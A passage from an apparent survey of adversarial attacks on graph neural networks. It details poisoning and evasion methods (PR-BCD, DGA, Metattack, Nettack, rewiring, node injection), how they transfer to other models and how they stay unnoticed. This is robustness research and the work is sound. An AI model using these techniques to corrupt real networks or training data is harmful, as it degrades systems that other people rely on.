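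Geisler and colleagues proposed the last two losses. Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the correctly classified nodes only (the table leaves out the division by their number). The tanh margin is

$$\mathcal L = \tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}\Big)$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $c^*$ is the correct class. It has the steepest slope at the decision boundary and flattens out on both sides.

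A greedy attack provably causes the largest possible number of errors if its loss has no slope for wrong predictions and a steeper slope for correct predictions nearer the decision boundary. The proof assumes that the attacked nodes don't affect one another and that the number of edge changes needed to change a prediction depends only on its margin. The first assumption is most plausible when the graph is large and the attack can change only a few edges. The second ignores other differences between nodes, such as how many edges each has.

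In a greedy attack on PubMed, a network of 19,717 papers, masked cross-entropy lowered a GCN's accuracy twice as much as cross-entropy did. With PGD, it did hardly better than cross-entropy, which Geisler and colleagues attribute to the projection. Once the model misclassifies a node, the node's gradient becomes zero, so the edge flips that caused the mistake stop gaining weight, while the projection still subtracts the same $\mu$ from them as from all the others. After a few steps, these flips are too weak to change the prediction, the model classifies the node correctly again, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin avoids this by continuing to reward flips for a while after the prediction changes, which moves the node a safe distance past the decision boundary.

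The choice of loss can matter as much as whether an attack is greedy or relaxed. Xu and colleagues found PGD stronger than a greedy attack. Geisler and colleagues found the greedy attack stronger on Cora-ML when it used masked cross-entropy and PGD used the tanh margin. With a budget of 10%, the greedy attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.1%, while PGD lowered it to 66.2%.

### Millions of nodes

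Metattack and PGD both store a value for every pair of nodes. At four bytes per value, a full matrix of these values takes 36 megabytes for Cora-ML, 1.6 gigabytes for PubMed and 115 gigabytes for arXiv, a citation network of 169,300 papers. For Products, a network of 2.4 million products, it takes 24 terabytes. The attack needs several times more memory than the matrix, about 20 gigabytes on PubMed.

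Most of these values end up as zero, because the budget allows relatively few flips. Geisler and colleagues use this fact in an attack called projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD):

1. Draw a block of $b$ node pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these probabilities only, then project them onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with probabilities above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, drop the lowest so that half the block is new.
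4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, refine the remaining probabilities and sample whole flips.

The memory needed on top of the model's grows with the block size $b$, not with the number of possible links. The block has to be larger than the budget because each pair can contribute at most one flip. A greedy version, GR-BCD, flips the best pairs in each block immediately and doesn't have this restriction.

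PR-BCD never examines most node pairs on a large graph. Products has nearly three trillion pairs, so even 500 non-overlapping blocks of ten million pairs each would cover less than 0.2% of them. The eigenvalue attack on DeepWalk also sampled its candidates at random, but only once, while PR-BCD keeps the promising pairs and searches for better ones to add. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10%, it lowered a GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, slightly below the 66.2% for PGD with all pairs. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, and smaller blocks needed more rounds.

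On arXiv, training a GCN and running 500 rounds of the attack took less than two minutes in total. On Products, changing about 2% of the links lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a neural network that ignores the links. But 2% of the links is more than a million, and few real attackers could change so many.

Attacks on single nodes can scale to larger graphs. Geisler and colleagues attacked PPRGo, a model that weights other nodes by their personalised PageRank instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour. To attack the links coming into one node, the attacker has to update only one row of the matrix behind these scores. The attacker can then compute the new scores with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which is differentiable and avoids inverting the whole matrix again. Since PPRGo keeps only each node's highest scores, the time and memory needed for the attack don't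 grow with the size of the graph. On a citation network of 111 million papers, each round took less than ten seconds and the attack fitted in 11 gigabytes of memory. With link changes limited to a quarter of the target's degree, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

These are mainly evasion attacks, but Geisler and colleagues also retrained models on graphs altered by the single-node version. With a budget of half the target's degree, the attack succeeded on 65% of Cora-ML targets against a fixed GCN and 79% after retraining. On Citeseer the rates were 66% and 78%. On arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of the degree, the rate fell from 92% to 82% after retraining. Edge flips computed against a fixed model can therefore also work as poisoning attacks on single nodes, though retraining may make them more or less effective.

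### One search for every budget

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, combined fractional links with a much shorter version of Metattack's unrolled training. Their Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA) gives each pair of nodes a score for how likely a link between them should be. It trains the surrogate once on the clean graph, and each round then has three parts:

1. Sample a sparse graph from the scores, drawing $k$ links for each node, with likelier links drawn more often.
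2. Take a single training step on that graph from the original weights, $\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$, in place of a full training run.
3. Change the scores in the direction that increases the model's loss at $\hat\theta$.

DGA does not use the budget in these rounds. At the end, it samples as many flips as the budget allows, favoring the pairs whose final scores differ most from the original graph. One search therefore works for every budget, while Metattack has to retrain for each additional flip.

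The table compares the methods on Cora. Accuracy is that of a GCN trained on the altered graph. Without an attack, it was 83.6%. Time and memory are for a budget of 5%.

| Attack | Accuracy, 1% of links | Accuracy, 5% | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 82.1% | 75.5% | 172 s | 22.0 GB |
| summed gradients, $\lambda=1$ | 82.2% | 77.1% | 692 s | 13.4 GB |
| DGA, first-order | 79.9% | 78.1% | 15 s | 1.6 GB |
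| DGA, finite differences | 81.2% | 79.5% | 24 s | 1.6 GB |

DGA did more damage than Metattack at the smallest budget and less at 5%. With 5% of the links changed on PolBlogs, DGA lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 87.0%, while Metattack lowered it to 76.4%. Liu and colleagues describe DGA's performance as nearly equivalent to the best existing attacks, which isn't true on this dataset. The summed-gradient shortcut saved memory in their tests but took four times as long as the exact meta-gradient.

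The first-order version of DGA ignores how the links affect $\hat\theta$. The finite-difference version estimates this effect by comparing gradients at two nearby sets of weights, but did less damage than the first-order version in seven of nine comparisons. This is surprising because ignoring the same kind of effect had made Metattack almost useless. DGA differs from Metattack in too many other ways, including its fractional links and random sampling, to tell why the results differ.

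*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) speeds up poisoning attacks in a different way. It builds on Meta-PGD, Mujkanovic and colleagues' earlier application of PGD to poisoning, but uses PR-BCD's random blocks instead of the full set of node pairs.

### Gradient attacks in 2025 and 2026

Most recent gradient attacks keep this basic design and change the kind of graph, the target or the last step. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025), for example, uses meta-gradients against models that predict links instead of classes. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* runs projected gradient descent on fractional flips, then keeps the flips with the largest values, up to the budget, instead of sampling. For the vector (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0) and a budget of one, it always makes the first flip. This avoids testing random draws but can miss a less likely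 set of flips that does more harm.

*Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) changes links and features together. Its method, JointPGD, takes gradient steps on both, limits the size of the feature changes, and samples whole link flips after the last step. The attack is used defensively, to produce difficult examples for adapting a pre-trained model.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) extends PR-BCD to graphs that may have several links between the same two nodes, such as repeated payments between two accounts. An adjacency matrix with a single 0 or 1 per pair cannot represent these links separately. The attack therefore uses an incidence matrix, which records the nodes each link joins, and searches for links to reconnect elsewhere. In each round it considers only a random subset of the links and a random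 subset of possible endpoints for each.

An attacker can also narrow the search by distance instead of at random. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) inserts new nodes into a graph and considers only links from them to nodes near the intended victims, on the grounds that links to distant nodes probably have negligible gradients. Such limits may weaken an attack. Geisler and colleagues found that, with a budget of half the target's degree on Cora-ML, PR-BCD fooled a fixed GCN on 65% of targets, compared with 51% for SGA, which searches only part of the graph. They suspected that this restriction was partly responsible for the gap, but SGA also computes its flips on a simpler surrogate, which could explain some of it.

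No gradient method is clearly the strongest. In tests by Ngo and colleagues on a graph neural network called GRAND, PGD had an average rank of 2.3, compared with 3.3 for the gradient attack FGA and 6.6 for Nettack. But the gap between PGD and FGA may not be meaningful, because the results varied widely. FGA's highest misclassification rate was 21.3%, with a reported spread of 26.2 points either way.

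The strongest challenge to gradient attacks comes from *EvA*, which instead uses a genetic algorithm, as Dai and colleagues did in 2018. *EvA* attributes their method's weak results to a poor loss function and poorly designed mutations. It redesigns both and reports a significant advantage over the best gradient attacks, and its results improve further with more computing time. If a gradient attack fails to lower a model's accuracy, that is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust. Geisler and colleagues had given the same warning about their own attacks, which are not guaranteed to find the most damaging flips.

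## Whether poisoned edges harm other models, 2018–2026

In research on images, attackers test whether an attack transfers by running the altered image through another trained model. With a poisoned graph, the other model hasn't been trained yet. The victim trains it on the altered graph, and the attack transfers if the model performs worse than it would have after training on the clean graph.

Every poisoning attack that uses a surrogate depends on some transfer from the surrogate to the victim model. Nettack and Metattack compute their flips on a linearised GCN, so even their results against an ordinary GCN involve a change of model. A harder test is a victim that works differently, such as DeepWalk, which learns its vectors without labels or features. If attacks also transfer to such models, someone who alters a public network once could harm everyone who later trains on it, whatever model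 they choose.

### Nettack against DeepWalk and Column Networks

Zügner and colleagues trained two other models, DeepWalk and a Column Network, on the graphs that Nettack had altered. A Column Network is a graph neural network that passes information between neighbours as a GCN does. The budget was again the target's degree plus two changes. DeepWalk can't use words, so the attacks on it changed only links. The table gives the share of targets that each model still classified correctly.

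| Model and network | Clean | Nettack | FGSM | Random | Nettack, influencers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, Cora-ML | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| DeepWalk, Citeseer | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| DeepWalk, PolBlogs | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Column Network, Cora-ML | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Column Network, Citeseer | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
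| Column Network, PolBlogs | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Nettack harmed DeepWalk about as much as it harmed the GCN. The Column Network was harmed less, although its design is closer to that of the surrogate. On the citation networks, this may be because the budget lets an attacker replace all of a paper's links. DeepWalk then has none of the paper's original links to learn from, while a Column Network can still use most of its words. But this can't explain PolBlogs, where the blogs have no word features and the Column Network was harmed least.

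On PolBlogs, random links to the opposing political camp lowered the Column Network's share of correct predictions from 0.92 to 0.56, and Nettack lowered it only nine percentage points more. On Cora-ML, Nettack did much more damage than random links but about as much as FGSM.

One pair of figures in the table looks wrong. DeepWalk classified 63% of the PolBlogs targets correctly on the clean graph but 91% after the influencer attack, as if the attack had helped. The clean figure is also surprisingly low. In Zügner and Günnemann's tests a year later, DeepWalk classified almost 95% of all the unlabelled blogs correctly. Nettack's targets include some difficult nodes, but a GCN classified 93% of them correctly. The two figures may have been swapped. If so, DeepWalk's accuracy fell from 91% to 63% under the influencer attack, which would match the pattern on the other networks, and direct Nettack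 did more damage than the table suggests.

### From DeepWalk to other models

The eigenvalue attack tests transfer in the opposite direction, because its flips are selected to harm DeepWalk. Bojchevski and Günnemann used it to remove 250 or 500 links, then trained several other methods on the remaining graph. Node2vec is a variant of DeepWalk with biased random walks. Label propagation spreads the known labels along the links without learning vectors. The table shows the change in F1 score in percent, with DeepWalk trained by skip-gram. The centrality rule removes the links with the highest eigencentrality.

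| Links removed | DeepWalk | node2vec | Spectral embedding | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, attack, 250 | −3.97 | −2.04 | −2.11 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora-ML, attack, 500 | −4.71 | −3.48 | −4.57 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
| Cora-ML, centrality rule, 250 | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.86 | −1.23 | −6.33 |
| Cora-ML, centrality rule, 500 | −1.22 | −0.64 | −0.51 | −2.69 | −0.64 |
| Citeseer, attack, 250 | −5.73 | −6.45 | −3.58 | −4.99 | −2.21 |
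| Citeseer, attack, 500 | −11.47 | −10.24 | −4.57 | −6.27 | −8.61 |
| Citeseer, centrality rule, 250 | −1.16 | −0.26 | +0.11 | −1.08 | −0.70 |
| Citeseer, centrality rule, 500 | −2.33 | −1.01 | +0.38 | −3.15 | −1.40 |

The attack did more damage than the centrality rule in 19 of the 20 comparisons. On Citeseer, node2vec's performance fell about as much as DeepWalk's, as expected given how closely related the two methods are. On Cora-ML, label propagation's performance fell nearly twice as much as that of DeepWalk, the model the attack was designed for. Label propagation uses only the links and the known labels, so it may be especially sensitive to the loss of a route between nodes.

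The GCN results are harder to believe. On Cora-ML, the centrality rule lowered the GCN's score by 6.33% with 250 links removed but by only 0.64% with 500. Both sets come from the same ranking, so the larger contains the smaller, and removing the second 250 links would have had to undo nearly all the damage from the first 250. The effect of the eigenvalue attack on the GCN also shrank, from 3.34% to 2.33%, when the budget doubled. The ICML 2019 version of the paper gives these figures without error bars or an explanation. Either some of them are misprints or the GCN's score varied by several percent between training runs. If it did, the 8.61% on Citeseer is uncertain too. The results for DeepWalk and node2vec grow steadily with the budget and are better evidence of transfer, but only between methods that learn from random walks.

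The test also covers only removing links. Adding links did more damage on PolBlogs, and these figures can't show whether false links chosen to harm DeepWalk would also harm a GCN.

### Metattack against DeepWalk

Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack, which corrupts the training of a GCN, also had large effects on DeepWalk in two of their three main networks, even though DeepWalk involves no such training. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that each model misclassified after an attack on 5% of the links. For each change, DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") chooses at random whether to delete or add a link. The last two columns show Metattack with 100 and with 10 training steps for the surrogate.

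| Network and model | Clean | DICE | Metattack, 100 steps | Metattack, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 16.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 29.7 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 20.3 | 22.8 | 28.1 | 31.5 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 28.5 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 29.9 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 34.8 | 39.1 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 6.4 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 5.3 | 10.2 | 59.0 | 16.8 |

The standard version, with 100 steps, had no effect on DeepWalk on Citeseer. The paper reports the same error rate and margin of error there for DeepWalk and the GCN (34.6 ± 0.7), which may be a copying error. But DeepWalk's error rate also changed little with other budgets. It was 35.2% with 1% of the links changed and 36.0% with 10%, compared with 34.8% on the clean graph.

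On Citeseer, however, DICE raised DeepWalk's error rate by about four points, and Metattack with the ten-step surrogate raised it by almost eleven. The ten-step version hardly affected the GCN, so changing one setting of the surrogate shifted most of the damage from one kind of model to the other. Zügner and Günnemann don't explain why. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model would have no obvious way to choose between the two versions.

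The attacker's choice of loss function also affects transfer. The version that sums gradients to save computation nearly doubled the GCN's error rate on PolBlogs when it used only the training loss, but left DeepWalk's almost unchanged at 5.8%. Giving half the weight to the loss on the unlabelled nodes raised DeepWalk's error rate to 21.5%. On PubMed, the same version, using only the loss on unlabelled nodes, raised DeepWalk's error rate from 21.8% to 27.4%, while DICE raised it to 25.1%.

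The 59% error rate on PolBlogs is worse than chance, since guessing at random between the two political camps would misclassify about half of the blogs. With 10% of the links changed, the version of Metattack that attacks the training loss raised the error rate to 73.7%. Reversing every prediction would then have been right about three-quarters of the time, so the vectors must still contain information about the two camps. The logistic regression learned to associate that information with the wrong camp.

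This could happen if the attack mostly linked the labelled blogs to the opposing camp. The classifier trains only on labelled blogs, so it would learn to assign vectors typical of one camp to the other. A budget of 5% allows about 836 flips, or nearly seven for each of the roughly 122 labelled blogs. For the less connected blogs, that could be more than their number of real links. But Zügner and Günnemann analysed the chosen links only on Cora-ML, so this explanation is a guess.

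### What the harmful links have in common

On Cora-ML, Zügner and Günnemann sorted the links that Metattack changed by whether they joined papers of the same class.

| Change | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| added | 9.4% | 71.4% |

Nearly 87% of the changes either added a link between classes or deleted one within a class. Both reduce homophily. GCNs, DeepWalk and label propagation all tend to give linked nodes similar predictions, so lower homophily should harm all of them.

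These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Of the links that Metattack added, 88% joined papers of different classes, which is hardly more than random additions would give. Cora-ML has seven classes, and if they were equally large, about 86% of random pairs of papers would be in different classes. With unequal classes, the share would be lower. Random deletions would also fall mainly within classes, because most existing links join papers of the same class.

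Zügner and Günnemann argue that reduced homophily can't fully explain the damage Metattack does, because DICE uses the true labels to reduce homophily with every change and still does less harm. When each attack changed 5% of the links, Metattack did more damage than DICE in eight of nine combinations of model and network. The exception was DeepWalk on Citeseer.

The comparison isn't entirely fair because DICE makes about as many deletions as additions, while 81% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were additions. Mara and colleagues found that, on citation networks, additions damage node embeddings more than deletions do at small budgets. A version of DICE that made four additions for every deletion would be a better test.

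Nettack's random baseline avoids this problem because it only adds links between the target and nodes in other classes. On PolBlogs, DeepWalk still classified 30% of the targets correctly after the random attack, compared with 6% after Nettack. Part of the gap may be because Nettack could also delete links. The rest must come from how Nettack chose which blogs of the opposite political leaning to link to the target.

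One likely difference is how many links the chosen nodes already have. A false link has more influence if the nodes it joins have few other links. In a GCN, a new link between two nodes that had one link each gets a weight of 1/3, while a new link between two nodes with ten links each gets 1/12. The difference is larger in the matrix that DeepWalk factorises. With a one-step window, the first pair's entry is about 30 times the second's before taking the logarithm. Consistent with this, Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack added links slightly more often to nodes with few links. It also tended to join nodes that were farther apart than average. But neither tendency was strong enough to clearly distinguish the false links from the real ones.

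Wu and colleagues (2019) found that attacks on GCNs tend to link nodes with dissimilar features, such as papers that share few words. Some defences filter out such links. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) includes a Metattack on PubMed with a budget of 20% of the links. The average similarity between the features of linked papers fell from 0.40 to 0.36 after the attack, on a scale where 1 means that the feature vectors point in the same direction. If all the changes were additions, the false links would have an average similarity of about 0.17.

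As an explanation, dissimilarity has the same weakness as class. Two papers picked at random usually share few words, so DICE also adds mostly dissimilar links. DeepWalk doesn't use the words, so a mismatch between them can't harm it directly. The mismatch can only be a sign of something in DeepWalk's input, such as a link between two distant parts of the network.

A more direct reason for transfer is that a GCN and DeepWalk both depend on short walks through the graph. In the earlier five-node graph, adding the false link 2–4 lowers the best dot product for nodes 4 and 5 in DeepWalk with a one-step window, and lowers the weight between them in a GCN from 0.41 to 0.35. It also connects nodes 2 and 4 in both models, with a GCN weight of 0.25 and a DeepWalk dot product of 0.29. An attacker who calculates the effect on one model therefore learns something about the other.

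This reasoning applies best to attacks that work by changing a node's surroundings, as Nettack does. Metattack harms a GCN mainly through its trained weights, which have no counterpart in DeepWalk, so there is less reason to expect the damage to transfer. This may be why Metattack's transfer is so uneven, but it doesn't explain why it did more damage to DeepWalk than to the GCN on PolBlogs. Zügner and Günnemann leave open what makes the links Metattack chooses so destructive.

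### Models whose features come from language models

The victim models described so far used simple features, such as a list of the words in a paper, or no features. Many newer systems pass each node's text through a language model and give the resulting vector to the graph neural network. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* tested 24 such systems, which combine eight ways of producing the features with a GCN, a graph attention network (GAT) and GraphSAGE. A GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features. The baseline used older features based on word counts or word vectors.

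The study used six attacks on the links. Nettack, SGA and NAG-R made up to five changes per target node, and every target had more than ten links. Metattack and another global attack, PGA, changed up to 20% of all links, and DICE changed up to 40%. Each victim model trained on the altered links, the original texts and labels for 10% of the nodes.

Language-model features usually reduced the accuracy lost under attack. With Nettack making five changes per target on PubMed, the baseline GCN's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 70.9%, but with TAPE features it fell only from 90.3% to 84.8%. TAPE prompts GPT-3.5 to explain each paper's likely class, then uses a smaller language model to turn the paper and the explanation into a vector. On Cora, the gain depended on which features were used. With text-embedding-3-large, OpenAI's commercial model, the GCN's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 61.1%, a relative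 loss of 32%, the same as the baseline's. Under attack, the GAT with these features reached 52.1% accuracy, slightly below the 54.0% of the GAT with word counts.

The PubMed results may explain why some features help more than others. In the table, "same-class neighbours" is the share of a paper's most similar papers, judged by their features, that belong to its class. The other columns show a GCN's accuracy before and after a Metattack on 20% of the links.

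| Features | Same-class neighbours | Clean | Attacked | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word frequencies (baseline) | 75.7% | 86.2% | 74.1% | 12.1 |
| LLaMA-2 | 76.2% | 87.9% | 73.1% | 14.8 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 82.3% | 88.8% | 76.5% | 12.2 |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 82.7% | 89.7% | 76.7% | 13.0 |
| KEA | 83.1% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 11.3 |
| SimTeG | 83.5% | 89.3% | 77.8% | 11.5 |
| TAPE | 91.8% | 93.1% | 84.9% | 8.2 |
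| ModernBERT | 93.1% | 90.4% | 83.6% | 6.8 |
| E5-Large | 93.4% | 93.1% | 84.7% | 8.4 |

The three sets of features that best separated the classes also lost the least. LLaMA-2, which separated them barely better than word frequencies did, lost the most. When the text alone nearly determines a paper's class, a model relies less on the links, so false links harm it less. Smaller language models can produce such features. ModernBERT and E5-Large have 400 million and 300 million parameters, while the LLaMA-2 model has seven billion. The study attributes the smaller models' performance partly to fine-tuning on the dataset itself.

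The choice of network mattered as much as the features. In the same attack on PubMed, GraphSAGE with word frequencies lost 5.2 points, less than the GCN lost with any of the language-model features. With TAPE features, GraphSAGE lost only 0.4. The study suggests that GraphSAGE does better because it preserves a node's own features, so false neighbours can't dilute them as easily.

Good features can do little to protect a GCN from SGA, a gradient attack that searches only part of the graph. The study tested SGA on Tape-arxiv23, a network of computer science papers from 2023 onwards. With five changes per target, the baseline GCN's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 24.8%. It fell from 76.1% to 24.5% with LLaMA-2 features, and from 77.8% to 44.2% even with E5-Large, the best of the eight feature sets. GraphSAGE with ordinary word vectors still classified 61.0% of the targets correctly.

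Some of the apparent robustness in these tests may be due to attacks transferring poorly between models. The study describes attackers who know the texts but not the victim's model, and it appears to use the same altered graphs for all 24 systems. If the attacks were computed with the older features, the baseline was closer to the surrogate than the other victims were. An attacker who used language-model features in the surrogate might do more damage to the systems that depend on those features. An unsuitable surrogate had similarly made an adversarially trained image classifier look more robust than it was.

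Metattack was also surprisingly weak here. Changing 20% of the links in Cora lowered the baseline GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 74.6%. Zügner and Günnemann had doubled a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML by changing 10% of the links. The two versions of Cora differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

The language models may also have been trained on the test papers and their classes. The study included Tape-arxiv23 to check for this, since GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021. TAPE features still helped on that dataset. Under Metattack, a GCN using them fell from 74.5% to 71.3% accuracy, while the baseline fell from 57.7% to 51.0%. The check is less useful for ModernBERT and Linq-Embed-Mistral, which appeared in 2024 and could have been trained on some of the papers. The study also deliberately included test data when fine-tuning E5-Large. This raised accuracy under attack but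 left the relative loss about the same, so leaked answers don't seem to be the main reason for the robustness.

Attackers can also target the text that a model relies on. The study altered the wording of the training papers by introducing typing errors, replacing words or rewriting sentences. These changes generally did less damage than false links, but rewriting sentences made Metattack much more effective against some systems. On PubMed, the rewriting lowered the accuracy of a GCN with E5-Large features from 84.7% to 77.1%, while the baseline fell only from 74.1% to 73.4%.

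## What counts as a small change to a graph

Nobody can check a large graph by eye, so most papers on graph attacks limit the number of edges an attacker can add or delete. This limit treats all changes alike, even though deleting one edge barely affects a node with 100 edges but disconnects a node that has only one.

A limit for the whole graph has the same weakness. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that a 5% budget on their 5,278-link version of Cora allows 263 flips, which the attacker can place anywhere. Those flips could isolate about 130 papers with two links each.

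### Nettack's two tests

Zügner and colleagues therefore added two tests to Nettack's budget, one for links and one for words. The test for links concerns the degree distribution, the share of nodes with each number of links. In many real networks it roughly follows a power law, with the share of nodes of degree $d$ proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. They estimate the exponent as

$$\alpha \approx 1 + |\mathcal D|\,\Big[\sum_{d_i\in\mathcal D}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac12}\Big]^{-1}$$

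where $\mathcal D$ lists the degrees of all nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ links. The test then compares two hypotheses. Under $H_0$, one power law produced the degrees of both the clean and the altered graph, and under $H_1$ each graph has its own exponent. With $l$ for the log-likelihood, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\,l(H_1) - 2\,l(H_0)$$

It is close to zero when a second exponent hardly improves the fit. Nettack makes a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004.

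A statistician would usually conclude that the distributions differ only when $\Lambda$ exceeds 3.84. With that threshold, the test raises a false alarm for 5% of pairs of samples from the same power law. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering worries more about missing it than about false alarms. The probability of a miss is hard to calculate, but it falls as the false alarm rate rises. They therefore accept a false alarm rate of 95%, which lowers the threshold to 0.004.

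This is less strict than it sounds, because the 95% applies to two independent samples, and the altered graph is a copy of the clean one with a few flips. For two lists of $n$ degrees, $\Lambda$ is roughly $n\delta^2/2$, where $\delta$ is the relative difference between their average log-degrees, measured from $d_{\min}$. With 2,000 nodes, $\delta$ can reach 0.2%, so if the average log-degree is 1, the total over all nodes can shift by about 4. Adding eight links to a paper with six raises its log-degree by log(14/6) = 0.85. If the eight new neighbours also had six links each, their log-degrees rise by 0.15 each. The total shifts by only 2.1, so the graph still passes even though the target's degree has more than doubled.

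The test for words uses a graph of features, in which two words share a link if they occur together in at least one paper. Let $S_u$ be the words of paper $u$, $d_j$ the number of words that occur with word $j$, and $E_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i$ and $j$ occur together and 0 otherwise. Nettack may add word $i$ if

$$\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} \;>\; \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{1}{d_j}$$

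The left side is the probability of reaching $i$ in one random step from a random word of the paper. The right side is half the highest probability any word could have. Suppose a paper contains "Bayesian", which occurs with 10 other words, and "method", which occurs with 1,000. The threshold is about 0.025. A word that has occurred with "Bayesian" but not with "method" scores 0.05 and passes, while one that has occurred only with "method" scores 0.0005 and fails. Deleting words is always allowed because it creates no new combinations.

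The tests barely weakened the attack on the surrogate, but they made its changes less conspicuous. Without the test on words, Nettack often added "david" to papers on neural networks, although no paper in that class contained it. With the test, it added words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which were already common in that class.

A graph can pass the degree test even when many of its links have changed. Gosch and colleagues show this with a swap that replaces the links $i$–$j$ and $u$–$v$ with $i$–$v$ and $u$–$j$. Every node keeps its degree, so $\Lambda$ is zero. But if $i$ and $j$ belong to one class and $u$ and $v$ to another, the swap turns two links within classes into two links between classes. An attacker could repeat the swap until most links join nodes of different classes. If the nodes in each swap have matching degrees, the swap also preserves degree assortativity, a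 measure of how much nodes tend to link to others of similar degree.

### Moving a link instead of adding one

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, limit the attacker to rewiring links. Each rewiring replaces a link between a first and a second node with a link between the first node and a third, which must be exactly two steps from the first. On a social network, this means dropping a friend and befriending a friend of a friend. The total number of links stays the same, but the second node loses one and the third gains one.

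They also argue that rewiring disturbs the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian less than other changes do. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the three nodes' values in an eigenvector, the eigenvalue changes by about

$$\Delta\lambda \approx (x_1-x_3)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2$$

Nearby nodes have similar values in the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. With $x_1=0.10$, $x_2=0.12$ and $x_3=0.13$, the change is 0.0005. If the link could go to a distant node with a value of −0.10, the change would be 0.04, about 80 times as large. An attacker who wants to poison a spectral embedding would prefer the distant node, so the two-step rule excludes many of the flips that would work best against such a method.

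Ma and colleagues tested rewiring on a fixed GCN that classifies whole graphs. Their attack, ReWatt, uses reinforcement learning to choose the rewirings. On REDDIT-MULTI-12K, a collection of 11,929 social-network graphs, three rewirings changed the predicted class of 23.4% of the test graphs, compared with 21.1% for RL-S2V using six additions or deletions. On IMDB-MULTI, a smaller collection, the rates were 23.3% for ReWatt and 3.3% for RL-S2V. When ReWatt could rewire up to 3% of the links, dropping the two-step rule raised its success rate on the Reddit graphs only from 38.7% to 42.8%.

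Rewiring also broke up fewer graphs. Among the Reddit graphs that ReWatt attacked successfully, the average number of disconnected parts rose from 2.6 to 3.02. The same number of additions and deletions raised it to 5.2.

A rewiring can still be drastic for the nodes involved. In the five-node graph with links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, moving the link 4–5 to 4–1 is a valid rewiring, but it leaves node 5 with no links. Whether a rewiring is realistic also depends on the kind of graph. Ma and colleagues avoided chemical data because moving a bond can produce an impossible molecule.

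### Adding new nodes

A spammer usually can't edit links between strangers, but he can open new accounts. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds nodes with features of his choice, links them to existing nodes, and leaves the original links unchanged. The budget limits how many nodes he can add and how many links each can have.

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that against a fixed linearised network without a defence, the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best attack on existing links, with an equal or smaller budget. In the proof, instead of using a false link between nodes $u$ and $v$, the attacker injects a node $w$, links it to both, and chooses its features so that the prediction for $u$ changes by the same amount. He can then adjust those features to do more damage.

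This further adjustment makes the attack easy to notice. Chen and colleagues show that each gradient step lowers, or at best preserves, the similarity between the features of $w$ and those of its target. They measure the homophily of a node by comparing its features $X_u$ with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}\Big(\sum_{j\in N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_jd_u}},\; X_u\Big)$$

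Here $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is usually cosine similarity. Injection gave many nodes values of $h_u$ far lower than any in the clean graph, while modifying existing links barely changed the distribution of $h_u$. A defender can therefore remove most of the harmful links by deleting links between dissimilar nodes.

An attacker who expects this can include homophily in his objective. Chen and colleagues subtract a reward for it from the loss that the attacker minimises:

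$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}} - \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|V_{\text{new}}|}\sum_{w\in V_{\text{new}}}h_w$$

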